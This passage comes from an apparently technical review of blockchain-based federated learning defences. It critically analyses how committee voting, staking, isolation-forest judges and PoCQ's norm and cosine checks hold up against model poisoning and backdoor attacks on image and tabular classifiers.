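The experiments tested only random noise in every parameter, not a backdoor. Such noise ruins a model's accuracy, so it is the kind of attack an accuracy score detects best. Unlike the fifth member in the example, the dishonest members did not try to suppress honest updates.

### How a captured committee could stay in power

Li and colleagues consider three ways to elect the next committee from the senders of accepted updates. The system can draw members at random, choose those with the highest scores, or combine scores with other factors such as connection speed. They regard election by score as the most secure option because it makes an attack harder.

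Li and colleagues argue that no malicious node can enter a committee if most members of the first one are honest. A malicious update needs the support of more than half the committee, and members are chosen by the scores they received from the previous committee. A malicious majority could therefore only come from an earlier malicious majority, and so on back to the first committee, which Li and colleagues call an "infinite dependency loop".

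The conclusion does not follow, because the committee scores updates and cannot tell what their senders intend. A malicious node can submit honest updates until it wins a seat. Li and colleagues consider this possibility next and calculate the chance that such nodes will win more than half the seats. With 1,000 participants, that chance becomes noticeable only when more than half of all participants are malicious.

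That calculation treats the election as a random draw among nodes that perform equally well. When nodes are elected by score, however, a group of attackers could combine their data, train better models than most honest clients and win more than their share of seats. Attackers are also more likely to win control of a small committee by chance than of the large ones that a pool of 1,000 allows.

Once attackers have a majority on the committee, they can keep it, because the committee's scores decide who sits on the next one. Suppose three of five members are malicious and three accomplices are training. The three members score their accomplices at 99 per cent and everyone else at 0 per cent, which fixes the medians at 99 and 0, so the accomplices win a majority of the next committee. The original three cannot be re-elected immediately, because they did not train, but they can submit updates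 in the next round and receive top scores from their accomplices. The two groups of three can therefore alternate indefinitely, however many honest nodes take part.

In the experimental configuration, which has 18 committee seats, two groups of ten nodes could keep control of the committee, provided they stay active and one group first obtains a majority. Those 20 nodes are 22 per cent of the 90 active nodes. Keeping control therefore takes far fewer nodes than the 50 per cent in Li and colleagues' analysis, which applies to capturing a committee by chance.

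Electing members at random would not necessarily end the cycle, because only nodes whose updates the committee has accepted are eligible. A captured committee could accept only its accomplices' updates. Drawing members from all registered nodes would remove the committee's influence over who succeeds it, but would also admit nodes that had never submitted a useful update.

Li and colleagues note that participants can return to an earlier model because the chain stores the old ones. But someone outside the committee would first have to notice the problem. The founding nodes, which manage admission and can expel devices, are the obvious candidates, so the system still depends on trusted managers.

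### Workers, validators and miners

*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) describes VBFL, a system that randomly assigns devices new roles in every round, so no group has to elect its successors. Workers train the model, validators vote on the workers' updates, and miners collect the votes into blocks. The experiments used 12 workers, five validators and three miners.

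Each worker signs its updated model and sends it to a validator, which passes it on to the other validators. Every validator tests every model and votes "positive" or "negative". Every miner then builds a block from the votes and the models. The block from the miner with the highest stake, meaning the rewards it has accumulated so far, becomes the official one. All devices read that block and average the models that received at least as many positive as negative votes.

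Chen and colleagues first had validators reject a worker's model if its accuracy fell too far below that of the last global model. This failed because honest training also lowered accuracy sharply. A global model combines what many devices have learned, and a few passes of training on one device's data undo some of that.

They therefore changed the reference. Each validator now trains the global model on its own data for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, and uses the result for comparison. For validator $v$ and worker $w$, let $L^v(1)$ be the validator's one-epoch model, $L^w$ the worker's model, and $A^v$ accuracy on the validator's test data. The validator votes against the worker's model if

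$$A^v(L^v(1)) - A^v(L^w) > 0.08.$$

For example, if the validator's own model reaches 93 per cent, a worker's model with 90 per cent passes and one with 60 per cent fails.

Chen and colleagues took the 0.08 threshold from the experiment itself. They logged the accuracy differences over 30 rounds, marked which belonged to malicious workers, and saw that most of those were above 0.08. They acknowledge that real validators would not have such a log, and suggest that a device could learn a suitable threshold from its own past results, but leave this to future work.

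The main experiment used MNIST's handwritten digits, divided randomly and equally among the 20 devices. Three devices, or 15 per cent, were malicious and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to their models. VBFL reached 87 per cent accuracy, 7.4 times that of ordinary federated learning under the same attack. This implies that ordinary federated learning reached about 12 per cent, close to random guessing among ten digits. Chen and colleagues did not test a backdoor.

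VBFL still ended up about ten percentage points below the attack-free run. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the malicious devices' data, which never contributed properly to the model. This is hard to believe, because 51,000 randomly chosen digits remained, easily enough to train a good classifier. More likely, some noisy models passed the threshold or validators rejected honest ones. The attack-free run can't be used to test these explanations, because its threshold was 1.0, at which validators accept everything.

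The voting was tested under easier conditions than it would face in practice. Every device used the whole MNIST test set as its "local" test data, so the validators differed only in the reference models they had trained. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how voting would work among validators with different private data. In a 2026 re-test with nine classes of medical images, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury found in *PoCQ* that VBFL excluded 10 to 40 per cent of honest updates even when there was no attack. However, the version they describe retrains the submitted models, which the original algorithm does not do.

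Chen and colleagues also had malicious devices reverse their votes whenever they served as validators, and the accuracy barely changed. But only three of the 20 devices were malicious, so a random draw of five validators includes all three in fewer than 1 per cent of rounds. The result shows that one or two malicious validators among five do little damage, but it doesn't show what happens when they have a majority.

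### What stake rewards in VBFL

A worker whose model is approved earns one unit per training example per epoch. In the experiments, each worker trained on 3,000 images for five epochs, so approval earned it 15,000 units per round. A validator earned one unit for each signature it checked and one for each vote, for a total of up to 24. A miner earned up to 60 units for checking the validators' messages.

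Workers therefore earn stake for agreeing with the majority of validators. A validator that reverses all its votes still earns its 24 units, so validators gain no stake by agreeing with one another. Workers also calculate their own expected rewards, and Chen and colleagues describe no check on the number of examples a worker claims. A malicious worker whose model passed could claim a million images and quickly accumulate more stake than any other device.

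The system uses stake only to choose among miners. The choice matters because a malicious miner might try to put false votes into its block. In three runs of 100 rounds each, the stake rule never selected a malicious miner. When miners competed to solve a computing puzzle, as in Bitcoin, malicious ones won six rounds at one level of difficulty and ten at another.

The malicious devices lost these contests because their noisy models earned them almost nothing as workers. A device with a backdoored but accurate model would earn the same 15,000 units as an honest one. It could then win the contest between miners, and the stake rule would treat it as one of the most trustworthy devices.

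VBFL blacklists workers whose models fail the vote in six consecutive rounds. An attacker could therefore avoid exclusion by sending an honest model every sixth round, even if all its poisoned models were rejected.

### Voting on the aggregate with tokens at stake

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that makes clients pay for mistakes. Randomly selected clients, called proposers, train the model and upload their updates to a blockchain, where a smart contract combines them. Other clients, called voters, test the combined model on their private data. Both proposers and voters must stake a fixed number of tokens before they act.

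The vote concerns the aggregated model, as in BaFFLe, but the test is cruder, because a voter uses a single overall score instead of separate errors for each class. If $s_k^t$ is the score that voter $k$ measures in round $t$, the voter accepts the new model when

$$s_k^t \ge (1-\epsilon)\, s_k^{t-1}.$$

In the experiments, $\epsilon$ was 0.05, so a voter that measured 80 per cent in the previous round would accept 76 per cent or more. Because the comparison is always with the previous round, small losses can add up. A model that lost just under 5 per cent of its score in every round would pass each vote and fall from 80 to about 48 per cent in ten rounds.

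Each voter has one vote, however many tokens it owns. The new model takes effect only if more than half the voters accept it. The smart contract then redistributes the stakes.

| Participant | If the majority accepts | If the majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Keeps its stake and shares any tokens in the proposers' pool | Loses its stake to the pool |
| Voter for acceptance | Keeps its stake and shares the losing voters' stakes | Loses its stake |
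| Voter for rejection | Loses its stake | Keeps its stake and shares the losing voters' stakes |

Suppose five clients propose a model, 45 vote on it, and everyone stakes eight tokens. If the voters reject the model by 30 to 15, the five proposers pay their 40 tokens into the pool, which goes to the proposers of the next accepted model. The 15 voters in the minority forfeit 120 tokens, which are split among the 30 in the majority, so each receives four. The system permanently removes any client that can no longer afford its stake.

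As in BaFFLe, a rejection does not identify the attacker, so all five proposers are penalised. If 10 per cent of 50 clients are malicious, a random group of five proposers includes at least one of them in 42 per cent of rounds. If 40 per cent are malicious, the figure is 93 per cent. Honest proposers survive only because they are in rejected rounds less often than malicious ones, who are present in every round they poison.

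Dong and colleagues observed this side effect. When many clients were malicious, high stakes shortened the time honest proposers stayed in the system. Clients started with 64 tokens, so at a stake of 32, an honest client could lose them all in its first two rejected rounds. Low stakes kept honest clients in the system for longer, but they did the same for attackers.

The updates are on the blockchain, so the smart contract could in principle have voters test each one. The design gives up the secrecy that secure aggregation provides but still cannot identify the attacker. Dong and colleagues treat additional privacy techniques as a separate problem.

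### Would a rational attacker vote honestly?

Dong and colleagues present a theorem according to which a malicious client has no reason to cast a dishonest vote. Let $\gamma$ be a voter's stake and $r$ the malicious share of the voters. If $r$ is below one half, a lying voter is in the minority and loses $\gamma$. If it is above one half, the liars win and divide the honest voters' stakes, so each gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$. Averaged over all values of $r$ from 0 to 1, the expected return is

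$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\, dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\, dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\gamma.$$

The average is negative, so lying loses money in the long run.

This calculation treats every possible share of malicious voters as equally likely, but attackers who work together know how many voters they control. They can lie when they have a majority, which is when lying is profitable, and vote honestly otherwise. The theorem also covers only gains and losses in tokens. An attacker who wants a bank's model to approve certain loans might be willing to lose a few stakes to achieve that.

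More seriously, the scheme pays voters for siding with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Suppose a backdoor affects a rare group of patients and only three of 45 voters have such patients. Those three see their scores drop and vote to reject the model. The other 42 notice nothing, accept it, and collect the three voters' stakes. A voter that wants to keep its tokens will learn to vote as it expects the others to, so the clients with the most useful evidence have the strongest reason to ignore it.

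BaFFLe's quorum also needs several clients to notice the same backdoor, but it does not punish those that do.

Dong and colleagues tested the voters' incentives with honest proposers and dishonest voters. The dishonest voters lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds. This follows almost directly from the rules, since the system assumes malicious clients are always a minority. In the main experiments, the malicious clients voted honestly and only submitted poisoned updates, so those results do not cover simultaneous attacks on the model and the vote.

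### Loans and chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues used two datasets, each divided among 50 clients. One contains loans from the Lending Club platform, and the model predicts whether the borrower will repay. The other contains 60,000 unevenly distributed chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, and the model is trained to detect ten diseases. Malicious clients trained on wrong labels while keeping their parameters close to those of the last global model.

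The table shows averages over five runs. The X-ray scores are AUROC values, which measure how reliably a model ranks patients with a disease above those without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dong and colleagues describe the loan scores as accuracy in the text and as AUROC in the graphs.

| Malicious clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, with voting | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, with voting |
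|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.975 | – | 0.695 | – |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Voting made little difference when 10 per cent of clients were malicious, but a large difference when 30 or 40 per cent were. At 10 per cent, a few wrong labels did not lower the score enough to trigger a rejection. In one loan experiment at this share, the voters accepted every model until about round 32.

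Dong and colleagues define malicious behaviour as an attempt to reduce the model's overall performance, and the attack they tested changed labels to do this. They did not test backdoors, and their assumptions do not cover a backdoor that leaves performance intact.

The X-ray test also avoided the hardest kind of uneven data. The collection has a few common diseases and several rare ones, and Dong and colleagues kept only the ten most common so that every client could have examples of each. The clients' data still differed, but no voter had to judge a model trained on a disease missing from the voter's own data.

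### What overall accuracy rewards

Overall accuracy measures how well a model handles the validator's typical data, so a backdoored update can score well and an honest update trained on unusual data can score badly.

Suppose a validator holds 1,000 images, 100 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and compares two submitted models with its own reference model. One comes from an attacker who planted the green-car backdoor but also trained carefully on ordinary images. The other comes from an honest client whose images are nearly all frogs.

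| Model | Frogs right (of 100) | Other images right (of 900) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator's reference | 70 | 730 | 80.0% |
| Backdoored | 71 | 732 | 80.3% |
| Honest, trained mostly on frogs | 98 | 600 | 69.8% |

Green cars are so rare that the validator probably has at most one, and misclassifying it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The backdoored model outscores the reference and passes VBFL's test, while the honest model scores 10.2 points below the reference and fails. In a committee system, the attacker would also have a better chance of getting a seat.

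The honest model's update could be useful despite its low score. When the system averaged the updates, those from other clients would offset much of its lost accuracy on cars and birds, and the new global model could become better at recognising frogs. Testing updates one at a time misses this because it scores each one as if it alone would replace the global model.

Electing committee members by score adds to the problem over time, because clients with common data score well, join the committee and then favour updates from clients with similar data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that electing the best scorers can make the uneven representation of data worse. They also take a high score as evidence that a client's data resemble those of other clients and that the client is not malicious. The first inference is reasonable, but the second is weaker because an attacker with ordinary data and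 a backdoor would score just as well as an honest client.

More validators help only if some of them have the affected images, and even then the median ignores their results if they are a minority. If two of five committee members have many images of green cars and measure 60 per cent accuracy while the other three measure 81 per cent, the score is 81 per cent. Using the median protects the committee from two dishonest members, but it also ignores two honest members who have found a real problem.

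Accuracy tests on single updates do make one kind of backdoor attack harder. Model replacement relies on averaging to shrink the enlarged update, but the validator tests the update before averaging. In the one-parameter example from the beginning, a validator that applies the attacker's +10.00 alone gets a parameter of 12.00 instead of about 3.00, and the resulting model will probably perform badly on ordinary data. To pass the test, the attacker would have to send smaller updates and use accomplices or many rounds to plant the backdoor.

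Clients that attack together can succeed while enlarging their updates less. In the CrowdGuard comparison, nine of 20 clients attacked together and defeated the accuracy tests in Zhao and colleagues' scheme. The scheme had no committee or stake, but adding either would not have changed what the clients measured.

### Reputation, bounded stake and a backdoor test

Later designs often keep the accuracy score and add other evidence. *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (Moore, Imteaj and colleagues, 2024) combines the committee's median score from Li and colleagues with a comparison of the updates themselves. It groups the updates into clusters by distance and excludes the smaller, less dense cluster from the average. Each device also has a trust score that rises or falls with its conduct over several rounds, and these scores determine which devices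 join the next committee.

The distance check can catch an update that is accurate but unusual, which the accuracy score alone would pass. It does not help clients with rare data, because their updates are also likely to end up in the smaller cluster. Devices lose trust for responding late as well as for sending divergent updates, so a slow but honest phone could end up with the same trust score as an attacker.

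Moore and colleagues tested the system on NASA sensor readings from aircraft engines, with up to 100 clients. They added noise and outliers to imitate malfunctioning devices and reported how the model's error changed, but they did not test a backdoor. The task was to predict a number, so accuracy could not be measured as the share of correct classifications. They do not explain how the committee's accuracy score applies to this task.

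Rangwala and colleagues describe two other designs that change who judges updates. In BlockDFL, a small, randomly selected committee votes on the global update. In FL-PBFT, participants use their local data to check a proposed global model before they confirm it. Random selection makes it harder for a committee to choose its successors, but the decision is still only as reliable as the test used to make it.

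*DICE* (2026), a system for adapting pretrained models, removes any validator whose stake falls below a minimum or rises above one and a half times that minimum, so no validator can become much more influential than the others. New validators gain influence only two rounds after they register, which prevents an attacker from adding identities at the last moment to affect the choice of a committee. *DICE* also aims to stop validators from copying others' results to claim the reward. Schemes that reward agreement encourage such copying, which would leave many apparently independent verdicts resting on a single evaluation.

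*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of accuracy-based consensus against a backdoor. It studies Proof of Federated Learning, an older design that divides clients into separate pools. Each pool trains and averages its own candidate model, and the blockchain nodes adopt the candidate with the highest accuracy on a public validation set. The paper also tests choosing the candidate with the lowest loss, which takes the model's confidence into account.

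The experiments used four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, with 75 clients per round. The attackers enlarged their updates and planted a backdoor triggered by a white box in the corner of an image. When only one pool contained attackers, choosing the best candidate usually excluded that pool's model. On CIFAR-10, selection by loss gave 96 per cent accuracy on the main task and 70 per cent on the backdoor, compared with 84 per cent and 86 per cent for ordinary averaging.

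García-Márquez and colleagues nevertheless count this as a successful defence, because the loss on backdoor inputs was 5.96, compared with 0.43 under ordinary averaging. An average loss that high means that the model confidently gave other answers for some of the images, so the backdoor had not fully taken hold. Their suggestion that the model gave the attacker's answer with little confidence cannot explain the figure, because a model that picks the attacker's class out of ten gives it a probability of at least 10 per cent, which limits the loss for that image to 2.3. Still, 70 per cent accuracy on backdoor inputs is far too high for a clean model. The accuracy figure may be inflated for all the defences, since none brought it much below 60 per cent on any dataset.

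When every pool contained attackers, Proof of Federated Learning learned the backdoor on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, whether the nodes selected candidates by accuracy or by loss. Planting a backdoor slightly worsens a model's performance on ordinary images, so a clean candidate tends to win a comparison. Without a clean candidate, the nodes adopt the most accurate backdoored model.

A committee in Li and colleagues' system has an even harder task because it averages all the updates that qualify instead of picking a single winner, so a backdoored update can enter the model without outscoring any honest one. In García-Márquez and colleagues' experiments, the versions that withstood attackers in every pool did so by replacing the averaging within each pool with robust rules such as Krum, which choose updates by their distance from one another rather than by accuracy.

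## Anomaly checks agreed and recorded on the chain (FIDELIS and PoCQ)

Abed and colleagues object that a committee member in VBFL or LBFL can give a noisy update a score of 97 per cent with little risk, because nobody else has the private data needed to repeat the test. Other nodes can read the vote on the ledger but cannot check the evidence for it. In LBFL, the later system, committee members briefly retrain each submitted model and also credit the sender for the dataset size and training effort the sender reports.

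The alternative is a check that other nodes can repeat with the same result. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) puts three established filtering rules into a smart contract: Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. In FIDELIS, clients agree on one anomaly detector and all apply it to every update. In PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality), small groups of nodes compare updates with one another and publish the measurements they based their votes on.

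### How an isolation forest works

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) uses an isolation forest as its detector, a standard method for finding unusual points in a dataset. *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2017) explains that anomalies are easy to separate from other points because they are few and differ from the rest of the data.

*RIFT* (2026) describes the algorithm, which builds many trees from random samples of the data. For each tree, it picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then splits each part in the same way until the points are separated. An unusual point tends to be isolated after only a few splits.

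If the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first cut can fall anywhere between 1 and 20. Of those 19 units, 16 lie between 4 and 20, so the 20 has an 84 per cent chance of being alone after one cut. The 3 has neighbours on both sides, so isolating it takes at least two cuts. On average, it takes 1.17 cuts to isolate the 20 and 3.44 to isolate the 3.

The forest turns this average into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(\psi)}, \qquad c(\psi) = 2H(\psi-1) - \frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}.$$

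Here $E[h(x)]$ is the average number of cuts over all trees, $\psi$ is the sample size and $H(m)$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. $c(\psi)$ is the expected number of cuts for a sample of that size. For five values it is 2.57, so the value 20 scores 0.73 and the value 3 scores 0.39. A score close to 1 indicates an anomaly, and the user chooses the threshold.

### Choosing a judge in FIDELIS

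In FIDELIS, the points are summaries of how a model behaves in training, rather than images or parameters. An applicant who wants a model trained supplies a starting model, an untrained isolation forest and a public dataset suited to the task.

1. Each client trains the starting model on part of the public data. For every batch of images, it calculates nine statistics of the gradients, including their mean, spread and largest value. It summarises each statistic over all batches with five numbers, which gives 45 numbers for the whole run.
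2. The client simulates many such runs and trains an isolation forest on the results. This forest is its candidate "judge".
3. Each client tests every candidate on the rest of the public data, which is clean. A candidate passes if it classifies the data as normal.
4. The clients encrypt their votes with a scheme that lets them add up the votes without decrypting them. Together they decrypt only the totals. The judge with the most passes wins and stays in use for the whole training.
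5. In each round, every client runs every submitted model on the public test data, calculates the 45 numbers and gives them to the judge. An update enters the average if more than half the clients vote for it. The clients sign their votes and record them on the chain.

Carney and colleagues expect malicious clients to submit judges that accept poisoned updates. The selection step does little to stop these judges, because it tests them only on clean data, and a judge that accepts everything passes that test perfectly. An attacker could produce a judge that looks legitimate by adding poisoned runs to the simulations, so that the forest learns to treat those runs as normal.

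The voting rule then helps the attackers. Suppose 25 of 100 clients are malicious. Honest clients test on the same public data and will mostly agree, so every working judge, including the attackers' judge, receives about 75 honest votes. If the 25 attackers vote only for their own judge, it wins by about 100 votes to 75. Encrypting the votes does not prevent this, because the attackers do not need to know how anyone else voted. Requiring judges to also flag some deliberately poisoned updates would make the test harder to pass, but only for the kinds of poisoning the clients thought to include.

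FIDELIS also depends on a suitable public dataset. Abed and colleagues argue that hospitals cannot assume one exists, since the records needed for it may not leave the institutions that hold them. Even where there is one, all clients in FIDELIS know the dataset and the chosen judge, so an attacker can test a poisoned update privately and adjust it until it passes. BaFFLe and CrowdGuard at least keep the validators' data secret from the attacker.

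### Flipped labels on cats and dogs

Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS with 50, 100 and 150 clients, which fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier to tell cats from dogs. Each client held 400 images of each animal, and the public data came from a separate collection of pet photographs. In the detection experiment, a quarter of the clients were malicious. Each of these relabelled 280 of its 400 dog images as cats, or 35 per cent of all its images, which is a conspicuous attack.

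The judge caught about 95 to 100 per cent of the poisoned updates when training ran for six epochs or more. Detection dropped in the fifth epoch, which Carney and colleagues do not explain. They specify only five epochs per client, so it is unclear how well the judge worked over that training length.

They also report an F1 score, which was mostly 70 to 75 per cent. F1 combines the share of poisoned updates that the judge catches with the share of its rejections that are correct:

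$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts poisoned updates caught, $FP$ honest updates rejected and $FN$ poisoned updates missed. With 100 clients and 25 attackers, a detection rate of 95 to 100 per cent and an F1 of 70 to 75 per cent imply that the judge wrongly flagged between 15 and 21 of the 75 honest updates. This is a high rate for clients who all held equal numbers of cats and dogs. Clients with very different data would probably fare worse.

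The aggregated model stayed above 98 per cent accurate with up to 35 per cent malicious clients. Carney and colleagues describe no run without the defence, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy the judge preserved. Accuracy may also have stayed high because the classifier was already pretrained and because honest clients with similar data can make up for one another's rejected updates.

Carney and colleagues did not test any backdoor attacks. A backdoored model gives correct answers on clean images, so its gradients on the public test data may also look normal, though the 45 statistics could still reveal a difference that accuracy does not. For future work, Carney and colleagues suggest covering more types of attack and letting smaller groups of clients do the checking. With 150 clients, the present rule requires 22,500 checks per aggregation.

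### Committing to an update before disclosing it

PoCQ's validators compare each update with the others from the same round instead of using public data. This creates a new problem, because a node that sees honest updates before submitting its own can copy one or shape a malicious update to resemble them.

Abed and colleagues prevent this with commitments. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed bid. Each node first publishes the hash of its update, and sends the update only after the ledger has closed to new commitments.

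Suppose hospital A's update is (0.12, −0.05) and its hash is 7c41. A publishes only the hash. Hospital B has done no training and wants to submit A's update as its own, but it cannot work out the update from the hash. It could guess two short numbers by trial and error, but a real update contains over a million. If B publishes 7c41 too, the ledger shows that A published it first, and the protocol expels B. If B waits until A discloses the update, it has missed the deadline. A cannot later switch to (0.15, −0.05) either, because the new numbers will have a different hash.

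An attacker can still learn from the previous round's updates. A group of attackers can also train honestly on their own data to see what normal updates look like, then agree on a malicious version before anyone commits. Commitments therefore hinder attacks that require the current round's honest updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor attack does not require those updates.

### Comparing size and direction

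The previous block's hash determines which four to six validators check each update, so a node cannot choose its own validators and anyone can work out which validators checked each update. A validator receives about five updates per round and checks each by comparing it with the others and with its own update.

The size test looks at each of the model's weight matrices separately. (A weight matrix is the block of parameters that connects one layer to the next.) For each matrix, the validator calculates the norm of the change, which is the length of the change treated as a list of numbers. The norm of (3, 4), for example, is 5. If $p_\ell$ is the norm for matrix $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ the median norm among the comparison updates, the ratio is

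$$r_\ell = \frac{p_\ell}{m_\ell}.$$

A ratio above 2.5 or below 0.1 counts as suspicious. The model in the experiments has four weight matrices, and an update fails if at least two have suspicious ratios. Abed and colleagues tolerate one suspicious ratio because an honest node with unusual data may differ strongly in a single matrix.

The direction test compares the whole update $U$ with $d$, the median of the comparison updates taken parameter by parameter. The update fails if

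$$\cos(U, d) < -0.1.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposed. Reversing the sign of every parameter leaves all the norms unchanged, so only the direction test can detect it. The limit is slightly below zero so that an honest update unrelated to the others can still pass.

The following invented measurements show how the two tests work together.

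| Update | Four size ratios | Cosine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, from unusual data | 2.8, 1.3, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.05 | Accept |
| With random noise added | 3.1, 4.0, 2.9, 3.3 | 0.10 | Reject |
| With all signs reversed | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | −0.45 | Reject |
| Backdoored, trained to look normal | 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 | 0.25 | Accept |

The votes count in proportion to the validators' reputations, and an update needs more than half the weight to enter the average. Reputation starts at 0.5 and changes according to whether the node's own updates pass:

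$$R' = 0.9R + 0.1 \text{ after acceptance}, \qquad R' = 0.9R - 0.1 \text{ after rejection}.$$

A node's reputation stays between 0 and 1, and PoCQ suspends the node if it falls below 0.1. This takes three consecutive rejections for a node that starts at 0.5 and six for one that starts at 1. The first suspension lasts five rounds, and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before. An attacker rejected every third round would never be suspended, because its reputation would settle between about 0.26 and 0.40.

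### How others expose a false vote

Each node publishes its four norms along with its hash, and each validator publishes the ratios and cosine behind every vote. If a validator rejects a rival's update and claims that two matrices have a ratio of 3.0, any node can recalculate the medians from the published norms and find that the true ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. A validator that publishes the correct values but still votes to reject contradicts its own evidence. In either case, the protocol expels the validator permanently, however many others support it.

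The cosine is harder to check because only the assigned validators hold the updates. If a validator invents a cosine of −0.6, the rejected node has to challenge the vote. The validator must then disclose the updates it compared against, including its own, so that others can repeat the calculation. It cannot substitute different updates, because their hashes would not match the hashes on the ledger. A node that challenges a correct vote loses some reputation.

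This procedure exposes false rejections but not all false acceptances, because only a rejected node may challenge a vote, and only the vote on its own update. A validator working with a backdoor attacker would want to approve the attacker's bad updates. If it does so and reports a made-up cosine that looks harmless, nobody has the right to demand the evidence.

Challenges also weaken privacy, because an attacker could submit a bad update, challenge its rejection and obtain several honest nodes' updates while losing some reputation. Even without a challenge, four to six validators see each update unmasked. Abed and colleagues state that no participant needs to see all of a round's updates, but the published algorithm does not specify how the nodes average the accepted updates without anyone collecting them all.

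### Fewer wrongful exclusions than VBFL and LBFL

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. They simulated 20 nodes over 50 rounds, with both evenly and unevenly distributed data. Four nodes were malicious and used one of five attacks.

- **Gaussian noise** adds a random number to every parameter.
- **Sign flipping** reverses the update.
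- **LIE**, short for "a little is enough", shifts the average honest update by an amount that stays within the normal variation between clients.
- **Min-Max** moves the update as far as possible without exceeding the distances between honest updates.
- **Fang** optimises the update against a copy of the defence.

The last three attackers could see all honest updates from the current round, which commitments should prevent. Abed and colleagues allowed this to make the test harder. The table shows averages over the five attacks, except in the two rows that count nodes, which show totals.

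| | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned updates excluded, uneven data | 39.3% | 28.9% | 57.6% |
| Honest updates excluded, uneven data | 1.1% | 7.7% | 76.5% |
| Poisoned updates excluded, even data | 40.9% | 34.3% | 61.6% |
| Honest updates excluded, even data | 0.2% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| Malicious nodes suspended or removed, uneven data | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Honest nodes suspended or removed, uneven data | 4 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
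| Main-task accuracy, uneven data | 76.7% | 76.0% | 71.0% |

PoCQ excluded 5 per cent of honest nodes at some point, compared with 31 per cent for VBFL and 53 per cent for LBFL, but it also excluded fewer malicious nodes than either. Abed and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable because excluding a hospital also removes its data from training, and PoCQ continues to test the updates of malicious nodes that remain. That argument holds only if the later tests can detect the attack.

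The comparison of wrongful exclusions should be fairly reliable because the gaps are large and, under uneven data, Abed and colleagues gave the rival methods the most lenient settings at which they could still train. PoCQ and VBFL differ in accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the node counts suggest that each attack was run only once, so this difference may be due to chance.

PoCQ's average detection rate combines two very different sets of results. The next table breaks it down for uneven data.

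| Attack | Poisoned updates excluded by PoCQ | Accuracy with PoCQ | Accuracy without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.0% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Sign flipping | 91.0% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| LIE | 0% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

PoCQ caught nearly all the crude attacks but almost none of the carefully shaped ones. Updates from the LIE attack even aligned more closely with the common direction than honest updates did, with an average cosine of 0.69 against 0.23. The missed attacks reduced accuracy only a little, and in two of the three cases the undefended system was slightly more accurate than PoCQ.

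All five attacks aim to make the model less accurate, and none plants a backdoor. Abed and colleagues mention backdoors as one possible aim of model poisoning, but they did not measure backdoor accuracy, so their experiments do not show whether PoCQ would detect a backdoor.

PoCQ's checks take little computing time. Validation took 125 milliseconds per validator per round, compared with 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL, because PoCQ calculates a few norms and a cosine instead of retraining models. Verifying signatures took another 171 milliseconds. The total of 296 milliseconds added about 8 per cent to the 3.6 seconds that each node spent on training, while VBFL added 45 per cent. These are computing times from a simulation. On a real network, each node would also have to send its update, about 6.6 MB for this model of 1.66 million parameters, to four to six validators.

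### Nine dishonest validators and other limits

In a separate experiment, Abed and colleagues had three, six or nine of the 20 nodes act as dishonest validators, rejecting every update assigned to them. PoCQ identified and removed all of them in each case, and removed no honest validators. With nine dishonest validators, the model was still 75.8 per cent accurate, compared with 77.6 per cent in the clean run. A simple majority vote could easily have failed, because nine of 20 nodes can outvote the honest nodes in many committees of four to six.

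The reason listed for every removal in the results is a vote that contradicted the evidence, so these lying validators had apparently not falsified their cosines convincingly. Abed and colleagues report no results for challenges, or for validators who vote to accept an accomplice's bad update.

Combining attacks was more damaging. With six lying validators and four Fang attackers among 20 nodes, PoCQ removed all six lying validators but none of the Fang attackers. It also suspended four honest nodes. These removals left the Fang attackers as four of the ten remaining nodes, which gave them a larger share of the average, and accuracy fell to 67.7 per cent.

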